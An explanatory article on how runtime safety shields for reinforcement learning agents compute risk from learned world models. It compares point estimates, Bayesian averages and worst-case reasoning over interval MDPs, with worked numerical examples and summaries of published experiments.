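# How a Runtime Safety Veto Should Handle Uncertainty in Its Learned World Model

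## How a safety veto computes risk from a learned model

A runtime safety veto checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those whose predicted risk of harm is too high. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, call it a shield. They have built shields mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a reward signal and has to try actions, some of them dangerous, to find out what they do.

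The veto needs a model of the world to predict risk. Engineers can sometimes write this model from physics or the rules of a game. Often, a program has to learn it from data instead, and then every probability in it is an estimate that may be wrong. So the veto also needs a rule for handling uncertainty in the model. Researchers have proposed several rules, which differ in how much useful behaviour they block, how much data they need and how they fail.

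### States, actions and a limit on risk

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions available in each state. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent is whatever picks the actions, such as a trained neural network or a planning program.

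The harm event is reaching any harmful state, such as one in which a drone has hit a building. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the veto checks for harm. The risk limit is the highest probability of harm within the horizon that the veto allows.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, explains why designers usually keep the horizon finite. Given unlimited time, an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost surely happen, so a limit on lifetime risk would forbid nearly everything. The survey suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

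A shield can miss delayed harm if its horizon is too short. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated crossroads, where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can cause harm late in the episode. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the higher-reward road and had a 40.1% chance of harm per episode, the same as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the chance of harm was 0.0%.

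### One decision, step by step

This example uses invented numbers. A drone flying beside a wall in gusty wind is either near the wall or far from it, and it can press on or pull back. If it presses on when near, it crashes with probability 10% and otherwise stays near. If it pulls back when near, it crashes with probability 2% and otherwise moves far away. When far, it moves near with probability 30% if it presses on and otherwise stays far, and it always stays far if it pulls back. The risk limit is 5% and the horizon is two steps.

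The drone is far from the wall and the agent proposes to press on. The model predicts that the drone will next be either near the wall (30%) or still far from it (70%). For each of these states, the veto computes the probability of a crash in the one remaining step by working backwards from the crash. A crashed drone has risk 1, and every other state has risk 0 when no steps are left. With one step left, a drone near the wall has a 10% risk if it presses on and a 2% risk if it pulls back. The veto uses 2%, since it can still force the drone to pull back at that step. A drone far from the wall has no risk of crashing in a single step. The proposed action therefore has a risk of 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.6%, and the veto allows it. If the drone had been near the wall, pressing on would have had a risk of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8%, and the veto would have replaced it with pulling back, which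 has a risk of 2%.

In general:

risk of action *a* in state *s* with *h* steps left = the sum, over next states *s′*, of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × (the lowest risk available in *s′* with *h* − 1 steps left)

The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps, but realistic environments can have enormous numbers of states. For an unlimited horizon, a program can repeat the backward step until the risk estimates settle. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these estimates approach the true risk from below, so a program that stops early understates the danger. They instead use algorithms that supply an upper bound.

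Some vetoes check the agent's chosen action and replace it if necessary, while others limit the agent to a list of permitted actions in advance. If no action meets the risk limit, the veto needs a fallback, such as a fixed emergency action (braking, landing) or the safest action available. Brorholt and colleagues permit every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's risk.

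A veto that applies a risk limit to each action separately can let the total risk exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a row of states in which the agent can always choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, under a limit of 10% within four steps. The veto permits the risky action at the first step because the agent could act harmlessly from then on, and it permits the action at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

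*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no veto can both keep the overall limit and leave every safe agent alone. In the proof, an agent lands in one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers one harmless action and one that leads to certain harm. Under an overall limit of 50%, an agent may take the harmful action in one of the states but not in both. The veto can observe only what the agent does in the state that came up, where an acceptable agent and an unacceptable one may both take the harmful action. To stop the unacceptable agent, it therefore has to interfere with acceptable ones too.

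### From absolute safety to probabilities

Shielding comes from work on reactive systems, which are controllers that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to learning agents. Its shield forbids any violation and treats the environment as an opponent in a game, so it guards against every possible outcome, however unlikely. It also intervenes early enough to prevent violations, for example by making a car heading for a cliff brake while it can still stop. The shield needs no probabilities, only a coarse model that includes everything the real environment can do. In many settings, however, every action carries some small risk, so a shield of this kind would permit no action.

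*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the absolute rule with a probabilistic one. Its threshold is relative to the safest available action. At a setting of 0.5, for example, the shield blocks any action more than twice as risky as that one. It therefore always permits at least one action, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in the smallest maze, with one ghost. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

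These early probabilistic shields calculate risk as if each probability in the model were exact, and people often describe them as assuming a known model. Jansen and colleagues, however, learned part of their model. They watched the ghosts in small mazes, counted how often each took a given turn, and used the resulting frequencies as exact probabilities. One reason they gave for the short horizon is that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. If the true risk per step is 2% but the model's estimate is 1%, the model's risk over ten steps is 9.6% when the true risk is 18.3%. A designer with a learned model therefore has a reason to shorten the horizon, while the crossroads result is a reason to lengthen it.

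Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, or marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield gives no protection there. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot correct a camera that fails to recognise an obstacle.

### Learning the model by counting

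A program can learn an MDP by counting. Each time the agent takes an action in a state, the program records which state came next. It estimates the probability of a next state as the number of times that state followed, divided by the number of times the agent took that action there. Brorholt and colleagues do this during training and, by default, rebuild the shield from the new estimates every 1,000 episodes. They assume the designer already knows which next states are possible and only the probabilities need to be learned, so the estimates leave out any harmful outcome the designer missed.

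Suppose an agent has taken an action 100 times in a certain state, and 2 of those tries ended in an accident. The risk limit is 5%. Assume for simplicity that any accident happens immediately and that the agent can continue without risk afterwards, so the action's total risk is a single unknown probability. The observed frequency gives an estimate of 2%, well under the limit.

The true accident rate could be well above the estimated 2%. An action with a true rate of 6%, which is over the limit, would produce two or fewer accidents in 100 tries about 6% of the time. An action with a true rate of exactly 5% would do so about 12% of the time. One accident in 50 tries and 200 in 10,000 would also give an estimate of 2%, but the estimate from 50 tries would be much less certain. A point estimate gives only a single number for each transition probability, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

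Even the single risk estimate depends on how the program smooths its counts. Programs often add a few imaginary observations of each outcome so that outcomes nobody has seen yet do not get a probability of zero. The smoothing in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments amounts to nine imaginary observations per outcome. For the 100 tries with 2 accidents, this gives a risk of (2 + 9) / (100 + 18), or 9.3%, and the veto would block the action. With 200 accidents in 10,000 tries, the same smoothing would hardly change the 2% estimate.

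### Chance and lack of knowledge

The example involves two kinds of uncertainty. If the true accident rate is 2%, nobody can predict whether the next try will end in an accident, and more data will not help. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the rate is 2% or 6% is called epistemic. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more tries would reduce it.

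Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use a car to illustrate the difference between chance and lack of knowledge. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force many times, the car will reach a slightly different speed each time, which is chance. If the car's mass is only known to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, that is lack of knowledge, which a better scale would resolve. An MDP with unknown probabilities combines the two, because the lack of knowledge is about the chances themselves. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) notes that the line between them also depends on how one models the problem. A flip of a coin with an unknown bias involves both.

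The ordinary backward calculation accounts for chance but not for lack of knowledge. One remedy is to keep an uncertainty set, the collection of models that the veto still treats as possible. The set represents lack of knowledge only if it contains one fixed, true model. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes another reading, in which the probabilities may change each time the agent returns to a state. That reading might suit the wind beside the wall, and under it no amount of data would narrow the set to a single model.

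### Three choices behind four labels

A designer makes three separate choices in deciding how a veto computes risk from a learned model. Four labels recur in this field: the point estimate, the worst case over an uncertainty set, the PAC guarantee and the most cautious plausible theory. They don't all describe the same choice, so they don't form a single scale from bold to careful.

A safety veto can keep a single model, a set of models, or a list of theories weighted by plausibility. An interval MDP represents a set of models by giving each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. Suilen and colleagues explain that it is one kind of robust MDP, which allows any set of next-state distributions for each state and action.

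The designer must also choose which member of the set the veto uses to compute risk. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose probability of harm is between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A veto that uses the worst member blocks the action, while one that uses the best member allows it, which lets the agent gather the data that would narrow the interval.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means here that the set of models, built from a finite sample, contains the true model with at least a stated confidence. It does not determine how the veto uses the set. Brorholt and colleagues use the same tally to produce a point estimate, intervals with a PAC guarantee, and intervals from an updating rule that has none. All of these approach the truth if the agent keeps trying every action forever, but only the PAC intervals have a guarantee for finite data. The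 experiments test shields that use the worst member of each kind of interval and shields that use the best, so they include an optimistic PAC shield, which is permissive.

| Label | What the veto keeps | Which member decides | What holds for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | One model | The only one there is | No finite-sample guarantee |
| Worst case (interval MDP or other robust MDP) | A set of models | The worst | Depends on how the designer built the set |
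| PAC guarantee | A set of models, often intervals | Left open | Contains the true model with a stated confidence |
| Most cautious plausible theory | Weighted theories | The worst among those with enough weight | Depends on whether the true theory is on the list |

The choices are not fully independent, because the backward calculation works with only some of them. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) puts many existing methods into one framework, in which they differ mainly in how they reduce the results from all possible models to one number (the average, the worst, the best or some percentile). The paper proves that, for a broad class of such rules, only the worst and the best can be computed backwards state by state if the true model is fixed but unknown. The average works if a new model is drawn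 at every step. A percentile rule ("safe under 95% of the plausible models") works in neither case, and finding the best policy under it is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

Their theorem concerns rewards, but averaging causes the same problem with accident risk. Suppose an action's accident rate is either 0% or 10%, with equal probability, and the agent takes the action 50 times. The chance of at least one accident is zero under the harmless model and 99.5% under the other, so the average is just under 50%. Working backwards with the average rate of 5% at each step gives 92%. This figure is too high because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that each step without an accident makes the harmless model more likely. Benyamine and colleagues think their result explains why researchers, despite much interest in averages and percentiles, have found no new rule since robust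 MDPs that the backward calculation can handle.

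## The case for acting on the best single estimate

The simplest rule for a veto with a learned model is to estimate each probability as well as the data allow and then calculate as if the estimates were exact. Many published shields do this, and there are both theoretical and practical arguments for it.

### Turning counts into one number

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes the observed data most probable. For a model learned by counting, it is the observed frequency, *k* / *N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in state *s* and *k* is the number of times *s′* followed.

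The smoothed estimate, which adds imaginary observations to the counts, starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the designer believes about the unknown probabilities before seeing any data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a common choice, the Dirichlet distribution, which is convenient because the program can update it by adding each count to the matching parameter. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable value after this update. If the prior has the same parameter α for each of *m* possible next states, the estimate is:

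P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ≈ (*k* + α − 1) / (*N* + *m*(α − 1))

So α − 1 is the number of imaginary observations of each outcome. For 2 accidents in 100 tries, α = 2 gives 3/102, or 2.9%, while α = 10 gives 9.3%, the same as Brorholt and colleagues' smoothing. With α = 1, the formula gives the observed frequency. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses α = 1 in its experiments, so its MAP estimates equal the maximum-likelihood estimates.

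### The practical case

A point estimate takes little memory and compute, because the program stores one number per transition and runs the backward calculation once. The method can also start without a model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), an agent explores slippery grid worlds while a program learns an MDP from the record of its moves. A shield built on that MDP then blocks risky actions as the agent gathers data for the next, more accurate model. The later shields prevented many safety violations.

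The rule also blocks few safe actions. If the limit is 5% and the veto has data from 100 tries of each action, it will wrongly block an action with a true risk of 2% only about 1.5% of the time, and one with a true risk of 4% about 21% of the time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) found that agents under maximum-likelihood shields often earned high rewards, though with few samples they frequently broke the safety limit.

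### The argument from expected harm

Suppose that a familiar action has an accident rate of exactly 4%. An unfamiliar one has a rate of either 1% or 7%, and the evidence favours neither. With a limit of 5%, a veto that guards against the worst case allows the familiar action and blocks the unfamiliar one. For a single decision, there is a good argument that this is a mistake:

1. The action either causes the harm or it doesn't, and the harm is equally bad whichever rate is the true one.
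2. Probabilities can express the veto's uncertainty about the rate. Here they are half and half.
3. The overall chance of harm is the average of the possible rates, weighted by those probabilities: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 7% = 4%.
4. If two actions have the same chance of leading to the same harm, the veto should treat them alike.

The veto should therefore allow both actions.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, made this argument against the way US agencies regulated chemicals. In their example, a person must choose between two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people per year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it causes cancer in 1 in 1,000. Someone who avoids the worst case picks A. The overall risk from B is 1 in 20,000, so choosing A doubles the person's chance of cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that risk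 aversion is irrelevant because the possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer, are the same with both chemicals.

A veto can make the same mistake when it replaces one action with another. Suppose the agent's proposed action has a true risk of 4% and the emergency action has a true risk of 2%, but the veto has much less data on the emergency action. If caution raises the estimates to 8% and 20%, the veto will pick the more dangerous action. Cautious estimates also compound: if an accident requires five independent failures and the veto doubles the probability of each, it overstates the risk by a factor of 32. Nichols and Zeckhauser would keep the estimates unbiased and apply the caution when making the decision. For a veto, that would mean lowering the risk limit from 5% to, say, 3%.

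The argument supports using the average of the possible rates, which can differ from both of the estimates defined above. With no accidents in ten tries and a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the most probable rate is 0% but the average is 1/12, or 8.3%. A veto with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the most probable rate and block it if it used the average. A designer who accepts the argument should therefore use the average, but many shields that rely on a point estimate use a different one.

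### When the same error recurs

A veto usually makes more than one decision. The unfamiliar action's true rate is the same on every use, so there is an even chance that it is 7% throughout and every use breaks the veto's 5% limit. Over 50 uses, the expected number of accidents is two for both actions, but the chance of five or more is 4.9% for the familiar action and 13.6% for the unfamiliar one. This matters if a cluster of accidents is worse than the same number spread out, or if the limit is meant to apply to the true rate.

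Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that many deaths in one incident are worse than the same number in separate ones. A better reply is that the veto can learn from repeated use of an action. If the unfamiliar action causes an accident on its first use, the probability that its accident rate is 7% rises from 50% to 87.5%. The average rate rises to 6.25%, so the veto blocks the action from then on.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, conclude that a decision-maker who can learn and change course should prefer the more uncertain of two options with the same average outcome. In their example, one treatment keeps a patient healthy half the time, while another has an unknown success rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Over two periods, a patient who tries the uncertain treatment first and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared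 with 1.00 on the known treatment.

This reply works only if someone notices the accident, survives it and has time to react. A thousand drones running the same model at the same moment would all make the same error before anyone could update the model.

The argument also has a mathematical problem, because it concerns one action while the veto looks several steps ahead. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes work by Mannor and colleagues on the bias that uncertain transition probabilities cause in multi-step value estimates. Using the average rate at each step overstates the risk if one accident is enough for harm, as in the earlier example of 50 uses, but it can also understate the risk. Suppose a crash happens only if the same manoeuvre fails twice in a row, and its failure rate is either 1% or 7%. The average rate of 4% gives a crash risk of 0.16%. The correct figure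 is the average of 0.01% and 0.49%, which is 0.25%. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that an averaged model combines chance and lack of knowledge in one set of probabilities. The averaged model therefore treats the two failures as independent, although they tend to occur together.

### Where the average comes from

The average also depends on the prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) writes the updated estimate as a weighted sum of the prior guess and the observed frequency, with the prior guess counted as a number of imaginary tries. Suppose one designer guesses a 10% accident rate and another guesses 1%, and both guesses count as 100 tries. After 2 accidents in 100 real tries, their averages are 6% and 1.5%, so with a veto threshold between those values, the first designer's veto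 blocks the action and the second's allows it. After 200 accidents in 10,000 tries, the averages are 2.1% and 2.0%.

A defender can reply that the prior is explicit, so others can criticise it, and that more data will correct it. This reply works for common events, but if the harm is rare or severe, the veto may have to act for a long time on little more than the designer's guess.

### Selection favours underestimates

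Suppose an action has a true risk of 6%, which is over the limit. It has about a 44% chance of causing five or fewer accidents in 100 tries, and a veto that uses the observed frequency will then allow it. In those cases the estimate averages 3.9%. With ten such actions and separate data on each, the veto has a 99.7% chance of allowing at least one.

The observed frequency is unbiased, meaning it equals the true rate on average over all possible samples. But the veto only lets through actions with low estimates. An agent that seeks reward will then tend to choose dangerous actions that have high rewards and happened to look safe.

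Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a general version of this for decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook calculation of the effect when all the options are equally good. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options, and about two with 30. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes the same bias when someone accepts any option whose estimate passes a threshold, which is closer to what a veto does.

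Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the designer knows that half of all actions have a true risk of 2% and half have 6%. An action with 5 accidents in 100 tries then has an 82% chance of being one with a 6% risk. Its expected risk is 5.3%, so the veto blocks it, even though its observed accident rate is within the limit. If the prior is right, using the same data to estimate risks and choose actions causes no bias, because the expected risk already accounts for how often dangerous actions look safe.

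So the selection objection is a reason to reject the raw frequency but not the average, though it does make the prior matter more. If the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous, as with driving fast, a prior fitted to all actions will be too optimistic about the ones the agent wants to take. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian methods are arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when there is selection. They work at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that look best in experiments. In a later version of the paper (2026), they estimate the prior from the data and adjust the correction to each experiment, which reduces the bias. A veto may lack the comparable cases needed to estimate a prior this way, especially for serious accidents.

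### Simulating futures in one learned model

Counting is impractical when the agent sees the world through a camera or a screen. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a latent world model, a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how actions change that state. Its shield needs no prior knowledge of how the environment works, only labels that mark which states are unsafe.

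When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in the learned model. Each begins with the proposed action and continues for 15 steps with the actions the agent would normally choose. Two more networks, called safety critics, estimate later violations, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. The risk limit is 10%, but the shield subtracts a 9-point margin for estimation error, so it allows the action only if at least 99% of the futures have no violation. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

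The safety critics push the other way. The shield uses the lower of their two cost estimates, because overestimates would make it too conservative.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many simulations the shield needs. If the model were perfect, 512 simulations would put the estimated risk within 9 percentage points of the true risk with more than 99.9% confidence. For a learned model, their theorem gives only about 75% confidence in the same margin with the same number of simulations. It also assumes that, in every state, the predicted probability of any set of next states is off by at most 0.09/30, or 0.3 percentage points. They call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

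They also give a bound for models learned by counting. In a grid world with four possible next states, reaching that level of accuracy with 95% confidence would take about nine million tries of each action in each state. For the neural network, they argue only that training reduces the error. Running more simulations cannot correct a bad model. If the true risk is 6% and the risk under the model is 2%, a million simulated futures will give an estimate very close to 2%.

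Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The same agent committed fewer violations with the shield than without it in all five. In *Kung-Fu Master*, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936, but in *Enduro* they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147. The best scores were about the same or higher with the shield. The tests counted violations and did not check whether the true risk stayed below 10%. Goodall and Belardinelli also acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when the agent has to learn every component from scratch.

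In later work, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the approach to continuous environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction.

### Predicting cost without a model

A veto can also skip the world model and learn to predict harm directly. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this with a backup critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. Cost is a number the environment assigns to unsafe behaviour. The agent starts with a budget for expected cost and carries the remainder from state to state.

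At each step, the agent proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action. The shield raises any share below the critic's estimate for that action. If the average share then exceeds the remaining budget, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action the critic rates safest. If even that action exceeds the budget, the agent must take it anyway.

The guarantee holds throughout training, provided that the starting budget covers the critic's own estimate of the lowest possible cost:

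expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

Here Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. If γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.1, the agent may exceed its budget by 20. The experiments used budgets of 5 and 10, so the guarantee would be of little use unless the critic were far more accurate. Nobody can measure Δ without knowing the true costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite conditions under which it shrinks towards zero, such as enough exploration in an environment small enough to list every state and action in a table. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget. Another result, that the shield need not rule out the best safe behaviour, holds only in environments without randomness.

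ProSh did well in tests on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. It stayed within its cost limit throughout on two tasks and after a few steps on two more. On the other two, which involve steering around hazards to reach a goal, its average cost was below the limit, but some of the variation between runs went above it. Only one competing method was safer on those two tasks, and it earned almost no reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, which would require the veto to estimate its own error as well as the risk.

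## The case for blocking on the worst case within probability intervals

A veto that relies on its best estimate of risk has no protection when that estimate is too low. It can instead use an interval MDP and compute risk from the worst probabilities that fit the intervals. These intervals usually come from counts, but for now we assume the veto already has them.

### What an interval MDP is

In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced the model that most researchers now call an interval MDP. It represents the set of all ordinary MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within given lower and upper bounds and add up to 1 for each state and action. The model does not rank these MDPs by likelihood, so a probability in the middle of its interval has no more weight than one at the edge.

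The veto works backwards as before, with one extra step:

worst-case risk of action *a* in state *s* with *h* steps left = the largest value, over all probabilities *p* that fit the intervals for *s* and *a*, of the sum, over next states *s′*, of *p*(*s′*) × (the lowest worst-case risk available in *s′* with *h* − 1 steps left)

The formula takes the largest value over the probabilities because nobody controls them. Papers often use the chance of staying safe instead of the risk, and call this a max-min problem because the agent maximises its chance of safety under the probabilities that minimise it.

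Alshiekh and colleagues' shield also uses a worst case, but it is the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. In an interval MDP, the worst case applies only to the probabilities, so an immediate crash whose probability is at most 0.1% adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

### Finding the worst probabilities

The extra step is an optimisation problem, but a short procedure solves it exactly. Suilen and colleagues describe it for rewards, and it works the same way for risk:

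1. Sort the next states from most to least dangerous, using the risks already computed for them.
2. Give every next state its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper bound before moving to the next, until nothing is left.

Suppose an action can lead to harm, to a risky state with a 10% chance of later harm, or to a safe state. The table gives each outcome's probability interval and the probability it gets under three ways of computing the risk.

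| Next state | Future risk | Interval | Best case | Point estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 0 to 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Risky | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Risk of the action** | | | **1.0%** | **4.3%** | **7.6%** |

The lower bounds add up to 0.70, which leaves 0.30 to assign. The first 0.04 goes to harm, which brings it to its upper bound. The remaining 0.26 goes to the risky state, which rises from 0.10 to 0.36, and the safe state stays at 0.60. The worst-case risk is 0.04 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.10, or 7.6%. Using the upper bound for both dangerous states would give 8%, but the probabilities would then add up to 1.04, even with the safe state at its minimum of 0.60.

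To find the best case, the program sorts the states in the opposite order. All of the remaining 0.30 probability then goes to the safe state, and the risk is 1%.

With a risk limit of 5%, a veto that uses the worst case blocks this action, while one that uses the point estimate or the best case allows it. Researchers call the worst-case veto robust and the best-case veto optimistic. A robust veto allows an action only if its risk is within the limit under every model in the set, and an optimistic veto allows it if its risk is within the limit under at least one. This action's risk is within the limit under some models and over it under others, so the data are not enough to determine whether the action is acceptable.

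The gap between the readings grows with the horizon, just as errors in a point estimate do. If the upper bound on crash risk is 4% per step, the worst-case risk over ten steps is 33.5%. A robust veto that looks far ahead may therefore block nearly everything until its intervals are narrow.

Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, use the fact that, for any fixed way of choosing actions, the same MDP in the set is the worst from every starting state. For an unlimited horizon, the worst-case figure is therefore the true risk in at least one member of the set, not a combination of different models at different states. With a finite horizon, the ranking of states by danger can change as the steps run out, so the figure can be higher than the risk under any single fixed model.

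### What the worst case protects against

If the true model is in the set, an action's true risk cannot be higher than its worst-case risk, so every action the veto allows is within the risk limit. A point estimate does not give this guarantee, because it can be lower than the true risk.

Blocking on the worst case deals with the selection problem. If the intervals contain the true probabilities for all actions at once, the veto allows no action whose true risk is over the limit, however hard the agent searches for a rewarding action that looks safe.

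Blocking on the worst case also accounts for errors that recur. In the earlier example of a manoeuvre that causes a crash only if it fails twice in a row, the average failure rate understated the risk. The worst case gives 0.49%, which is the crash risk if the failure rate really is 7%. The calculation also needs no weights for the possible rates, so designers with different priors but the same intervals would get the same answer.

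The argument from expected harm still applies, because a robust veto treats a familiar action as safer than an unfamiliar one with the same average risk. PRISM's software tutorial *Autonomous drone* gives an example. A drone has to cross a small grid without hitting obstacles. The best estimate of the wind is the same everywhere, but the uncertainty about it grows towards the right. One route passes close to an obstacle, and another goes around the obstacles, where the wind is more uncertain. Learners have to find how much uncertainty it takes for the route beside the obstacle to be better in the worst case.

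One argument for blocking on the worst case is that the risk limit applies to the true rate, not the average. This is a good argument when the veto decides whether to allow an action. It is weaker when the veto must choose among actions that are all uncertain, because the one with the lowest worst-case risk may just be the one with the most data.

### A shield built from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) applies the worst-case rule to offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. The shield limits which actions the program can use while it computes the policy. It is not a live monitor, but a live veto could use the same risk figures.

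The designer must label the unsafe states and the target states that the agent should reach, and must know which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. The limit must also be feasible, meaning that every state has at least one action that meets it in the worst case.

The method builds probability intervals that together contain the true MDP with at least a chosen confidence, which was 90% in the experiments. For each action, it computes the worst-case probability that the agent reaches a target state without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is greater than 1 minus the limit on the probability of failure. Failure means either entering an unsafe state first or never reaching the target.

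They prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, every action the shield permits meets the limit in the true MDP. If the intervals contain the true MDP, the true probability of success is at least as high as the worst-case one, so an action that passes in the worst case also passes in the true MDP. The theorem covers only what the agent could still achieve after each action. A policy's total risk can exceed the limit because the shield does not count risk already taken.

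If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield permits the action that comes closest and any others within a small margin of it (one percentage point in the Pac-Man test). The theorem does not cover such states, because it assumes the limit can be met.

Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two existing methods for improving on the baseline policy that produced the data. The first, SPIBB, keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever the data are scarce, which is safe only if the baseline is safe. The shielded version therefore also removes blocked actions from the baseline. The second, DUIPI, lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes.

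They tested both methods with and without the shield on four benchmarks:

- Random MDPs are randomly generated and contain traps. They have 50 states according to the paper's tables and appendix, though its main text says 100.
- In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it stays to the edge of a waterfall.
- Frozen Lake is a slippery 8-by-8 grid with holes.
- The Pac-Man test is a simplified game in a 7-by-7 maze with two ghosts that move at random. It has 117,649 states.

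The limit was 20% in the first three and 1% in Pac-Man. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, collecting a new dataset, computing a policy and evaluating it on the true MDP in every run. They report the average result over all runs and over the worst ten.

The shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones on both measures when datasets were small, and about the same when they were large. The difference was largest in Pac-Man, where the worst ten runs with the shield were on average better than the typical run without it at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative score, which would have meant falling into holes. But with little data, their policies avoided the holes without ever reaching the goal. The theorem allows this because it requires only that the agent could still reach the goal safely.

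These results show that the shield helps, but they are weaker evidence for the worst-case rule itself. Galesloot and colleagues did not test a shield based on point estimates, so some of the benefit may come from having any shield at all. They also inferred safety from rewards, but a positive score does not show that the risk was within the limit.

The fallback probably mattered a great deal in the small datasets, where the shield helped most. With ten observations of an action in the 50-state benchmark, the paper's formula gives a margin of more than 60 percentage points on either side of each estimated probability. Few actions could pass a 20% limit with intervals that wide. In such cases the shield mostly ranks actions by worst-case risk and permits the least risky, without the theorem's guarantee.

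In some benchmarks, the baseline with blocked actions removed scored lower as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues explain that more data narrows the intervals, which reduces the worst-case risk, so more actions pass the same limit. With little data, the wide intervals had added an extra safety margin, and a limit chosen for small datasets turned out too loose for large ones.

### Why designers choose intervals

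A designer could describe uncertainty more precisely than with a separate interval for each transition, but Galesloot and colleagues chose intervals because they allow efficient computation of the worst case and are supported by standard software.

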